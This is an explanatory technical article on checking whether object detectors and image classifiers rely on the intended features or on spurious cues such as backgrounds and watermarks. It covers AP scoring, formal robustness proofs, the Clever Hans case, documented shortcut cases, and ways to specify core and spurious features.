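# Functional verification of convolutional object detectors: checking that a network uses the right features

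## What an object detector computes and what a correct label shows

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label such as "boat" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier returns one label for the whole image. Detectors are used in cars, railways, aircraft and hospitals, where a missed object can lead to someone being hurt. Developers mostly judge them by output-level testing, which compares the network's labels and boxes on test images with the ones that human annotators drew. Functional verification checks whether the features that produce a label are the intended ones. A feature here is a pattern in the image that the network responds to, or the internal unit that responds to it. A detector that labels a boat "boat" because of the water around it passes the output-level test but fails functional verification.

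### From pixels to features

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products, then repeats this across the image. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Its sum is 0 on an evenly grey patch and 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The sums for the whole image form a feature map, which for this filter has high values where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right. A simple function, usually the ReLU, then sets negative sums to zero.

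The next layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so its filters respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures. Some layers also shrink the maps. Each value deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the image, often larger than the object, so a value at the centre of a boat can carry information about the water.

Training starts with random weights. It runs the network on labelled images, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The labels specify the correct output but not which patterns the filters should respond to.

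*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared the units in a scene classifier's 13 convolutional layers with 1,825 visual concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 object parts, along with some materials and colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but more parts (25). The network had formed features for aeroplanes and other objects even though it was trained only on scene labels.

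### From features to detections

In a detector, the stack of convolutional layers is called the backbone, and further parts turn its feature maps into boxes. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes SSD, a widely used detector in which the backbone and some extra layers produce feature maps at six scales. Two small groups of layers, called heads, then process every map. The classification head computes class scores, and the box head computes coordinates. SSD does this in one pass, whereas two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then label each region.

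Even a tiny detector predicts many candidate boxes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. It divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. It outputs 125 numbers per cell, or 25 per box: four for position and size, one for confidence and 20 for the classes.

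Most candidate boxes contain no object or duplicate another box, so the detector filters them. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for the YOLO family. The detector assigns each box its most probable class and discards boxes below a confidence threshold, which is 0.25 in the paper's experiments. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box. The detector outputs the boxes that are left.

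Many current detectors combine convolution with transformer parts, whose attention layers let each position in the image use information from every other position. DETR (2020) feeds the output of a convolutional backbone into a transformer, and RT-DETR (2024) uses a hybrid encoder to reach real-time speed, according to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026). Such detectors predict the final set of boxes directly and, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), do not use non-maximum suppression. *TriCCOT* (2026) instead uses a convolutional network to propose boxes and an attention-based classifier to label the cropped contents. Attention over the whole image makes an object's surroundings easily available to the class score, so the question of which features produced a label also applies to these designs.

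### Scoring the detections

Annotated and predicted boxes rarely coincide, so evaluators measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box around a boat is 80 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box has the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right. They share 70 × 40 = 2,800 pixels and together cover 3,200 + 3,200 − 2,800 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.78.

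A detection is correct (a true positive) if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated object reaches a set value, commonly 0.5. Each object can match only one detection. A detection without a match is a false positive, and an object without a match is a false negative. For example, a detector might return four boxes labelled "boat" for a harbour photograph with three annotated boats. As the detections are counted one at a time, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the three boats found so far.

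| Confidence | Where the box lies | IoU | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | boat A | 0.78 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | a buoy | 0 | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | boat B | 0.62 | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | part of boat C | 0.40 | false positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector has two true positives, one false positive and one missed boat. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false positive, the buoy, but also loses boat B. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a confidence threshold by taking the area under the precision-recall curve. At each level of recall, evaluators use the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. Precision is then 1 over the first third of the recall axis, 2/3 over the second third, and 0 over the last third because no detection matches boat C. AP is 1/3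 + 2/9, or about 0.56. If a match required an IoU of 0.7, boat B would also be unmatched and AP would fall to 0.33.

COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, averages AP over several IoU requirements and over all classes. *GTR* (2026) reports COCO scores between 53.6 and 59.4 out of 100 for its family of real-time detectors with extra pre-training.

An average of this kind leaves out a lot of information, even about the outputs. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) compared two versions of the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO, object by object. The version with the lower AP still found objects that the higher-scoring one missed. In another test, a detector did worse overall on images with added noise but found some objects it had missed in the clean versions. A per-object comparison reveals such cases, but it doesn't explain why the network found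 one boat and missed another.

### Two networks with the same score

A toy example shows how two detectors can produce the same output from different features. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 boats, all afloat, and 1,000 cars, all on dry roads. Two detectors share a backbone and a box head, so they draw the same good box around each vehicle. They differ only in the classification head. For each box, let h be 1 if the backbone's hull feature is active and 0 if not, and let w be the same for a feature that responds to water around the box. The hull network computes its boat score as σ(6h − 3) and the water network as σ(6w − 3), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

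| Image | Hull network's boat score | Water network's boat score |
|---|---|---|
| boat on water (in the test set) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| car on a dry road (in the test set) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| boat on a trailer (not in the test set) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| car on a flooded road (not in the test set) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

On every test image h equals w, so the two networks give identical outputs. They therefore have the same AP and the same value for any other metric computed from those outputs. Testing on more photographs in which h equals w would not distinguish the networks.

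Real test sets usually contain a few exceptions, but these may not be enough to show which network uses the right features. If 10 of the 1,000 boats are on trailers, the water network misses those 10 and has a recall of 99%. A hull network that misses 20 boats because of motion blur has a recall of 98%. A developer who chooses by recall would pick the water network and discover the mistake only after it fails to detect boats in a boatyard.

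A network can draw a tight box around a boat while relying on the surrounding water to label it. In SSD, separate heads compute the box coordinates and the class scores, so the two outputs can depend on different features. Cropping the image to the box before labelling it, as *TriCCOT* does, removes much of the context (everything in the image outside the object), but a rectangle around a boat still has water in its lower corners.

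The outputs also reveal little about how the network reached them. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) points out that a perception network's final outputs cover only a few concepts, because labelling more would cost too much, and that people cannot interpret its intermediate values directly. A pedestrian detector, for example, outputs "pedestrian" but nothing about heads or arms. The paper extracted such concepts from inside the network and tested them against logical rules, demonstrating the method on two object detectors.

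Functional verification of the boat detectors could likewise examine which internal feature drives the score. It could also use images that show a hull without water or water without a hull, such as the image of the boat on a trailer. This second approach still relies on the network's outputs, but the tester chooses images that separate the two features, whereas an ordinary test set only samples what is common. Both approaches require someone to decide first that the hull is a core feature, meaning part of the object, and that the water is a spurious one, meaning it often appears with the object but isn't part of it.

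### What a formal robustness proof covers

"Verification" has another established meaning for neural networks. Formal robustness verification proves that a network's output keeps some property for every input in a defined set. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, F is the network, x an image, C a set of altered versions of x, and φ the property of interest, such as the label. The claim to prove is that φ(F(x′)) = φ(F(x)) for all x′ in C. C usually contains every image made by changing each pixel value in x by at most a small amount ε. At ε = 2/255, each colour value may move up to two steps in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For the 52-by-52 image above, that allows up to 5 to the power of 8,112 different images, too many to test individually. A proof covers them all. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, calls the result "a certificate rather than a test-set score".

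One way to get such a proof is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes 2a − b, and the allowed changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through the last layer gives intervals that bound every possible output. *VerifIoU* (2024) extended this method to the IoU formula for a network that locates runways, and left non-maximum suppression for later work.

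In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) state three properties to prove about a detector: no alteration in C makes it miss an object, misclassify one, or report one that is not there. Most verifiers cannot handle the division in IoU, so the team replaced "IoU > τ" with the equivalent "intersection − τ × union > 0" and added it to the network as extra layers. They ran 680 queries on images of handwritten digits, using small networks that detect a single object. The verifier proved 183 safe, found a damaging alteration for 240 and left 257 undecided. For traffic signs at ε = 0.01, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the number of images with a damaging alteration from 4 to 58.

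Verification has progressed since then, though mostly on reduced models. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, the best tool solved 91.7% of the instances on the small YOLOv2. The property to check was that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Complete proofs remain out of reach for full-size detectors. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids steep growth in running time in the worst case. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic interval methods could need over 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network with 640-by-640 images. Lébé and colleagues add that box regression, IoU matching and non-maximum suppression make guarantees hard to obtain.

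Liu and colleagues therefore settle for a statistical guarantee on standard YOLO models. They test 37,000 random alterations of an image and can then conclude, with 98% confidence, that an alteration drawn the same way makes the detector miss the object at most 2% of the time.

None of these guarantees establishes which feature the label depends on, and a network can satisfy one while using the wrong feature. Suppose the water network averages the blue values of the pixels around the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs "boat" if the average exceeds 0.5. If the average in a photograph is 0.8, changing every pixel by at most 2/255 (about 0.008) moves the average by at most that much, so the label cannot change. This proves that the label is robust, and the same proof works for any maximum change ε below 0.3, even though the network does not use the hull.

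Suppose the hull network requires a brightness difference of at least 0.1 between the hull and the strip beside it. In the photograph, the difference is 0.2. An alteration can darken one area and brighten the other, shrinking the difference by up to 2ε, so the proof holds only for ε below 0.05. The water network's guarantee is six times as wide. The reverse error is also possible, since a network that uses the hull can fail the proof if its response to the hull is fragile.

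This choice of C excludes the trailer photograph, because replacing water with tarmac changes thousands of pixels by far more than 2/255. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes the focus of formal network verification as "limited to verifying local robustness properties", which concern only the neighbourhood of given inputs. Mathematically, however, C does not have to consist of small pixel changes. If it contained images of the same boat against many different backgrounds, a proof would rule out the water network, and the formal method would perform functional verification.

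Such a set is hard to define. Allowing every pixel outside the boat to take any value would be too strict, because the set would then include patterns built to mislead even a good hull network. One classifier benchmark in the 2026 competition takes a more promising approach. It connects the classifier under test to a network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and requires a proof that covers a whole range of the generator's settings. Six tools solved all 72 instances. For boats, the generator would have to produce the backgrounds that occur in use, and the proof would hold only for backgrounds the generator can produce.

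## How networks get correct labels from the wrong cues

### Clever Hans

The best-known case of correct answers from a wrong cue is that of Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add, read and spell, and usually gave the right answer even when someone other than von Osten asked. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), a scientific commission announced on 9 December 1904 that Hans could not reason and that von Osten had trained him unintentionally. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who ran the decisive experiments, published them in 1907.

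In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes two versions of each test, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. With number cards, the horse Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. To test addition, two people each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the test was repeated immediately with both people knowing the sum.

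Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly with the questioner in view and 6% without. Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without noticing, and Hans stopped.

Finally, Pfungst gave the signal at the wrong moment. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. The earlier tests had shown that Hans depended on the questioner, and these showed that the questioner's movement could determine the answer whatever the question was. Testers of a network can likewise remove a suspected cue from a photograph or add it where it doesn't belong.

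A tester who blurs only part of a cue in a photograph may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the cue. Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans had a similar problem. The first blinders he used on the horse were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that Hans didn't need to see the questioner, as several observers did.

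Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the horse's name. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates "Clever Hans" behaviour with a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and works only while those features appear with the object.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

One of the most cited image cases also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It computes fixed statistics about edges in small patches, summarises them for several regions of the image, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier.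 Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

The team then computed attribution maps, which are heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to one output. The highest values for the network lay on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier lay on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse photographs carried such a tag. When the team erased it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

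This fault was unintentional. The tags came with the photographs, and users of the benchmark had overlooked them for almost a decade. The tags don't account for the whole score, because four in five horse photographs had none. Clustering the heatmaps showed that the classifier also relied on hurdles and other things commonly found around horse riding, and in some images on the horse and rider themselves.

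The same classifier recognised boats mainly by water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". In pictures of boats at sea, a sail or a person that hid some of the water counted against the label "boat".

The convolutional network learned its own shortcut, using padding at the image borders as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. On aeroplane photographs, this mostly produced strips of plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. This fault also arose naturally, and the researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

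In the wolf case, by contrast, researchers created the fault on purpose. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on the background, so it does not show how often networks learn to use snow when nobody has selected the photographs to cause it.

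The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. They first saw ten of the classifier's answers, including two errors (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they were shown which parts of each image had supported the answer, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without these explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. But more than half of the students had missed the cue in the first round, even though they had seen both errors.

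A medical classifier can use signs of where an X-ray was taken as a cue for disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional classifiers in the ordinary way on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The team evaluated the networks by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

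Because the rates differ so much, the hospital alone is nearly enough to predict pneumonia. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the pooled test set, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs. A rule that always scores Mount Sinai higher ranks these pairs correctly without using the lungs. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, and the team measured 0.861.

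The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Its scores within each source were much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Networks trained on only one source scored about the same on that source (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data hardly improved pneumonia recognition within either hospital, so the high overall score depended on comparisons between images from different hospitals.

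To test this explanation, the team built five training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the two sources. The networks trained on these sets, unlike the ones above, were made as demonstrations.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
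| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia.

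It is less clear which mark the pneumonia networks used. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the case as a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific markers, which is more than the experiment showed. Covering the token might not have helped, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

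Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%).

### Why training favours the easy cue

Since the labels don't specify which features to use, training rewards both a hull feature and a water feature if both help to predict "boat". The water feature is easier to learn. A single filter in the first layer can respond to blue, and averaging its output over the lower half of the image gives a usable water feature. A hull feature has to combine edges into parts and parts into a shape over several layers, and it has to work for different types of boats seen from different angles. Delzer and Bender describe a general tendency,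 known as simplicity bias, for networks to learn the cues that are simple to fit when several cues predict the label. Examples of such cues include background textures, colour casts and watermarks.

Learning an easy cue can make it harder for a network to learn a more difficult one. A hypothetical training set contains 1,000 boats, 950 of them on water, and 1,000 cars, 950 of them on land. The correct boat score is 1 for a boat and 0 for a car. At the start, the network gives every image a score of about 0.5, so each score is off by about 0.5. If the network learns the water feature first, the best scores it can give using water alone are 0.95 for images with water and 0.05 for images without. These scores are off by 0.05 on 1,900 images and by 0.95 on the other 100, for an average error of 0.095.

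With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the gradient that each image contributes to a weight is proportional to this gap between the score and the correct answer. A hull feature that works equally well on land and water now gets only about a fifth of the gradient it would have had at the start (0.095 against 0.5), and half of that comes from the 100 mismatched images. Without them, the gap could shrink to almost nothing, and training would do little to teach the network about hulls. Even with them, a large network may memorise those 100 images instead of learning about hulls.

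How easily a network learns a cue also depends on what it has already learned. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their convolutional network didn't use the copyright tag partly because it had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs whose classes include zebras and a type of horse. It already had features for horse-like animals before it was trained on the tagged pictures. The same network still learned to use the blue strips, so pretraining offers only partial protection.

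Testing often fails to reveal the shortcut because developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. If 95% of the boats in the collection are on water, so are about 95% of the boats in the test set. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives a text example in which the worse of two classifiers scored higher on this kind of test. Both sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The original scored 94.0% on test posts from the same source, while a version trained without many of the words that don't generalise, such as author names, scored 88.6%. On websites about the same two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

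Images from a new source are a better test, but some cues appear with the object wherever the images come from. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to recognise the tube, which is much easier to see, and do well at every hospital that treats patients this way. It might then miss patients who don't yet have a tube, and they need the diagnosis most.

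These results are all about classifiers. A detector's classification head also learns by reducing the error on its labels, so it too can get correct labels from the wrong cues, but how much a given detector relies on the background has to be measured.

### Accuracy by group

One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each combination of object and cue. Suppose the test set has the same proportions as the hypothetical training set, and a network labels an image "boat" if it contains water and "car" if not.

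| Group | Images in the ordinary test set | Correct | Images in a balanced test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat on water | 950 | 950 | 500 | 500 |
| boat on land | 50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| car on land | 950 | 950 | 500 | 500 |
| car on water | 50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| all | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) |

The network scores 95% on the ordinary test set even though it gets all 100 mismatched images wrong. On a test set with four groups of equal size, it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Its accuracy on the worst group is zero in both test sets.

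In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) obtained almost the same numbers from a real classifier. They took small photographs of cats and dogs and, with 90% probability, gave each cat a red patch and each dog a blue one. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures reached 96.5% accuracy on test images patched in the same way. With random patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%. Random colours have the same effect as equal groups because the colour no longer indicates which animal is in the picture.

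A rule that used only the patches would be right on the 90% of images with the matching colour and on about half of the rest, or 95% overall. With random colours, it would be right on 50%. The network's results are only slightly better than these, so it had learned very little about cats and dogs. Its internal activations also followed the patches. In one cluster of 4,578 images with similar activations, 4,576 had a blue patch. Because the researchers planted the cue deliberately, the result shows how far a shortcut can displace the intended features but doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are.

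When the cue is less obvious, networks tend to mix the two kinds of feature. Waterbirds is a benchmark that pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly in the expected combination. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists standard training at 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% on the worst group. A network that used only the background would score close to 0% on the worst group, and one that used only the bird should do about equally well on all groups.

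Training that minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error raised worst-group accuracy to 89.9% but lowered average accuracy to 91.5%. The network could therefore learn the bird features, but a developer who selected networks by average accuracy would have rejected the one that used them better.

Group accuracy is imprecise when a group is small. With only 50 boats on land, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Someone also has to suspect the cue beforehand, because the test images have to be sorted by it. Nobody would have sorted the PASCAL photographs by copyright tag before the heatmaps highlighted it.

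### Unplanned cues in standard ImageNet classifiers

UNBOX, which Carnemolla and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for cues without such a list and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The search starts from a text prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, the classifier scores it for a chosen class, and two language-model agents rewrite the prompt according to whether the score rose or fell. This repeats for up to 1,000 rounds. UNBOX also generates pictures of individual words taken from the most successful prompts and keeps the words whose pictures score highest. On the Waterbirds dataset, a version of the search found "water" for the waterbirds and "branch" for the landbirds, consistent with the known background cue.

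The team applied the method to two standard ImageNet classifiers, neither of which had been deliberately trained to fail. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, water, waves or sea animals often triggered the label "snorkel", while the snorkel itself contributed little. The "daisy" label depended more on background vegetation than on the flower's shape, and the "baseball player" label depended on the general look of outdoor sport. The other classifier, a vision transformer, uses attention instead of convolution. It labelled typing scenes "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and labelled classrooms and notice boards "library".

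These are selected examples, and the team did not count how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have this problem. The pictures were also artificial, so a high score for a picture of waves shows that waves can produce the label "snorkel", but not how often the network depends on them when it labels a real photograph of a snorkel. Measuring that would require photographs of snorkels with the water removed. Both classifiers are older designs, from 2015 and 2020, so the examples show that these cues persist in standard models, but not how far the newest models share them.

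Because the search uses text prompts, it can also miss cues that a classifier relies on. It did poorly on howler monkeys, which often appear against dense foliage in ImageNet. The relevant mixture of textures and shapes is hard to describe, so rewriting the prompt barely changed the score.

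## Deciding which features the detector should use

A developer can check a detector's features only against a stated requirement. "Recognise boats by the boat" is too vague to test because it leaves open whether the wake or the reflection in the water counts as part of the boat. The most detailed attempts to define what counts as part of an object come from research on image classifiers.

### Core and spurious features

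*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) counts a feature as core if it is always part of the object's definition, and as spurious if it only tends to accompany the object, as fingers do for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi first defined a feature as spurious if removing it would leave the label unchanged, but this wrongly included parts of the object that aren't needed to recognise it. For example, the people who applied this definition marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of view.

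*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a core feature as essential to the class because it is part of the object, like fur for an otter. It describes a spurious feature as one that the class doesn't require and that can also appear in images of other classes. Read literally, the second definition brings back the problem with the dog's limbs, but the annotators were asked only whether a feature was part of the object.

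Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. In one study, a unit in the network responded to flowers, which made it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features found in that study, 63.8% were core for some other class.

Marking features by hand in over a million ImageNet photographs would be impractical, so Singla and Feizi had people label a classifier's internal units instead. They used a classifier trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by the weight connecting it to the class score, and kept the five units with the highest products.

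Five crowd workers then judged each feature. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the areas that activated it, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They chose whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer decided the label. Across 232 classes, workers marked 160 of 1,160 class-feature pairs as spurious, including all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

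Wang and colleagues extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Among 5,000 pairs, they found 630 spurious features, spread over 357 classes. In a second study, workers confirmed for 95% of the pairs that the unit responded to the same thing across a larger set of images.

These labels depend on human judgement. For one unit linked to the Alpine ibex, one worker saw the animal's head and leg in the highlighted area and another saw background. The questionnaire also covers only where a feature is, so a unit that responds to an otter's brown colour and one that responds to its outline would both count as core. A detector specification needs more detail than this.

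### Three kinds of requirement

A location requirement states where the evidence for a label must lie, usually inside the object's box or outline. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) describes a violation by a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The network used the bars of a hurdle as evidence when labeling a horse's pixels.

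A part requirement specifies which components the detector should use, such as a pedestrian's head or a car's wheels, while a property requirement specifies which qualities it should use, such as shape but not colour. A detector that recognises frisbees by their red plastic would meet the location requirement but fail a property requirement that excludes colour.

The COCO class "frisbee" is a useful example because frisbees usually appear with other objects. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) ranks people and dogs as the most informative other categories for recognising them. The object itself is simple: a plastic disc, usually 20 to 25 centimetres wide, with a pronounced lip around the edge. A specification could look like this:

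| Kind | Requirement | Change to a clear photograph | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The disc is enough for the label | Replace everything outside its outline | "frisbee" |
| Location | The surroundings are not enough | Remove the disc and keep the people, dog and grass | no frisbee |
| Parts | The rim and flat top count, but a printed logo doesn't | Erase the logo | "frisbee" |
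| Parts | No small piece of the rim is indispensable | Cover a quarter of the rim | "frisbee" |
| Properties | Colour doesn't count | Recolour the disc | "frisbee" |
| Properties | The round shape counts | Make the disc square, with the same colour and material | no frisbee |

The location tests use the disc's outline because its bounding box can contain a lot of context. A disc seen face-on fills 79% of its box. A disc tilted so that it looks like a diagonal ellipse, five times as long as it is wide, fills only 30%, and the rest may be grass or a dog's muzzle. COCO includes object outlines, so testers don't have to draw them.

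For each class, the property requirements need the most thought. A detector should ignore colour when recognising a frisbee but needs it to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Engineers can also write requirements as logical rules about concepts the network represents internally, as in the fuzzy-logic tests of pedestrian detectors.

Shape cannot always identify an object either. From a distance, a white dinner plate has the same outline as a white frisbee, and a person would use the table or the park to tell them apart. If the specification bans all use of context, the detector cannot reliably distinguish them.

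### When context is legitimate

People rely heavily on context when an object is small. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) showed people COCO photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. When the rest of the photograph was hidden, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67% of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). Showing the whole photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that context also helps people infer what a partly hidden object is.

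Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate. Khani and Liang (2020) give a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Suppose the correct answer is 2a + 2b, where a and b are core features, and a spurious feature s equals a + 2b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2. Among the models that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

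Without s, that model is 2a, which ignores b. With s, the model is a + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares (2) than one weight of 2 (4). Since s equals a + 2b, this model computes 2a + 2b, which is right on every new example. The spurious feature supplied information about b that the training data lacked. If s were a − 2b instead, the same model would compute 2a − 2b and do worse than the model without s.

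The example is a linear model with fewer training examples than features, but Khani and Liang found related effects in a convolutional classifier that predicted whether celebrities in photographs wore lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the classifier more sensitive to another spurious cue, earrings.

The argument against letting a detector use context is that context misleads it when the scene is unusual. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard. On a set of difficult photographs, many with unusual backgrounds, cropping around the object raised a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0%. Cropping to the centre of the image instead gave 13.8%, so enlarging the picture doesn't explain most of the gain.

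Still, they argue that some context is useful. Many fungi grow in particular surroundings, and a classifier that used whole images identified 47.6% of fungi, compared with 45.0% for one trained and tested on crops. Their method compares the confidence of the crop and whole-image predictions, after adjusting for how clearly the crop contains an object, and keeps the more confident one. It scored 25.6% on the difficult photographs and 83.4% on ordinary ImageNet images, where the whole-image classifier scored 82.4%.

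Misleading context also affects people. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people recognised objects pasted into unrelated scenes less often than objects shown with no scene.

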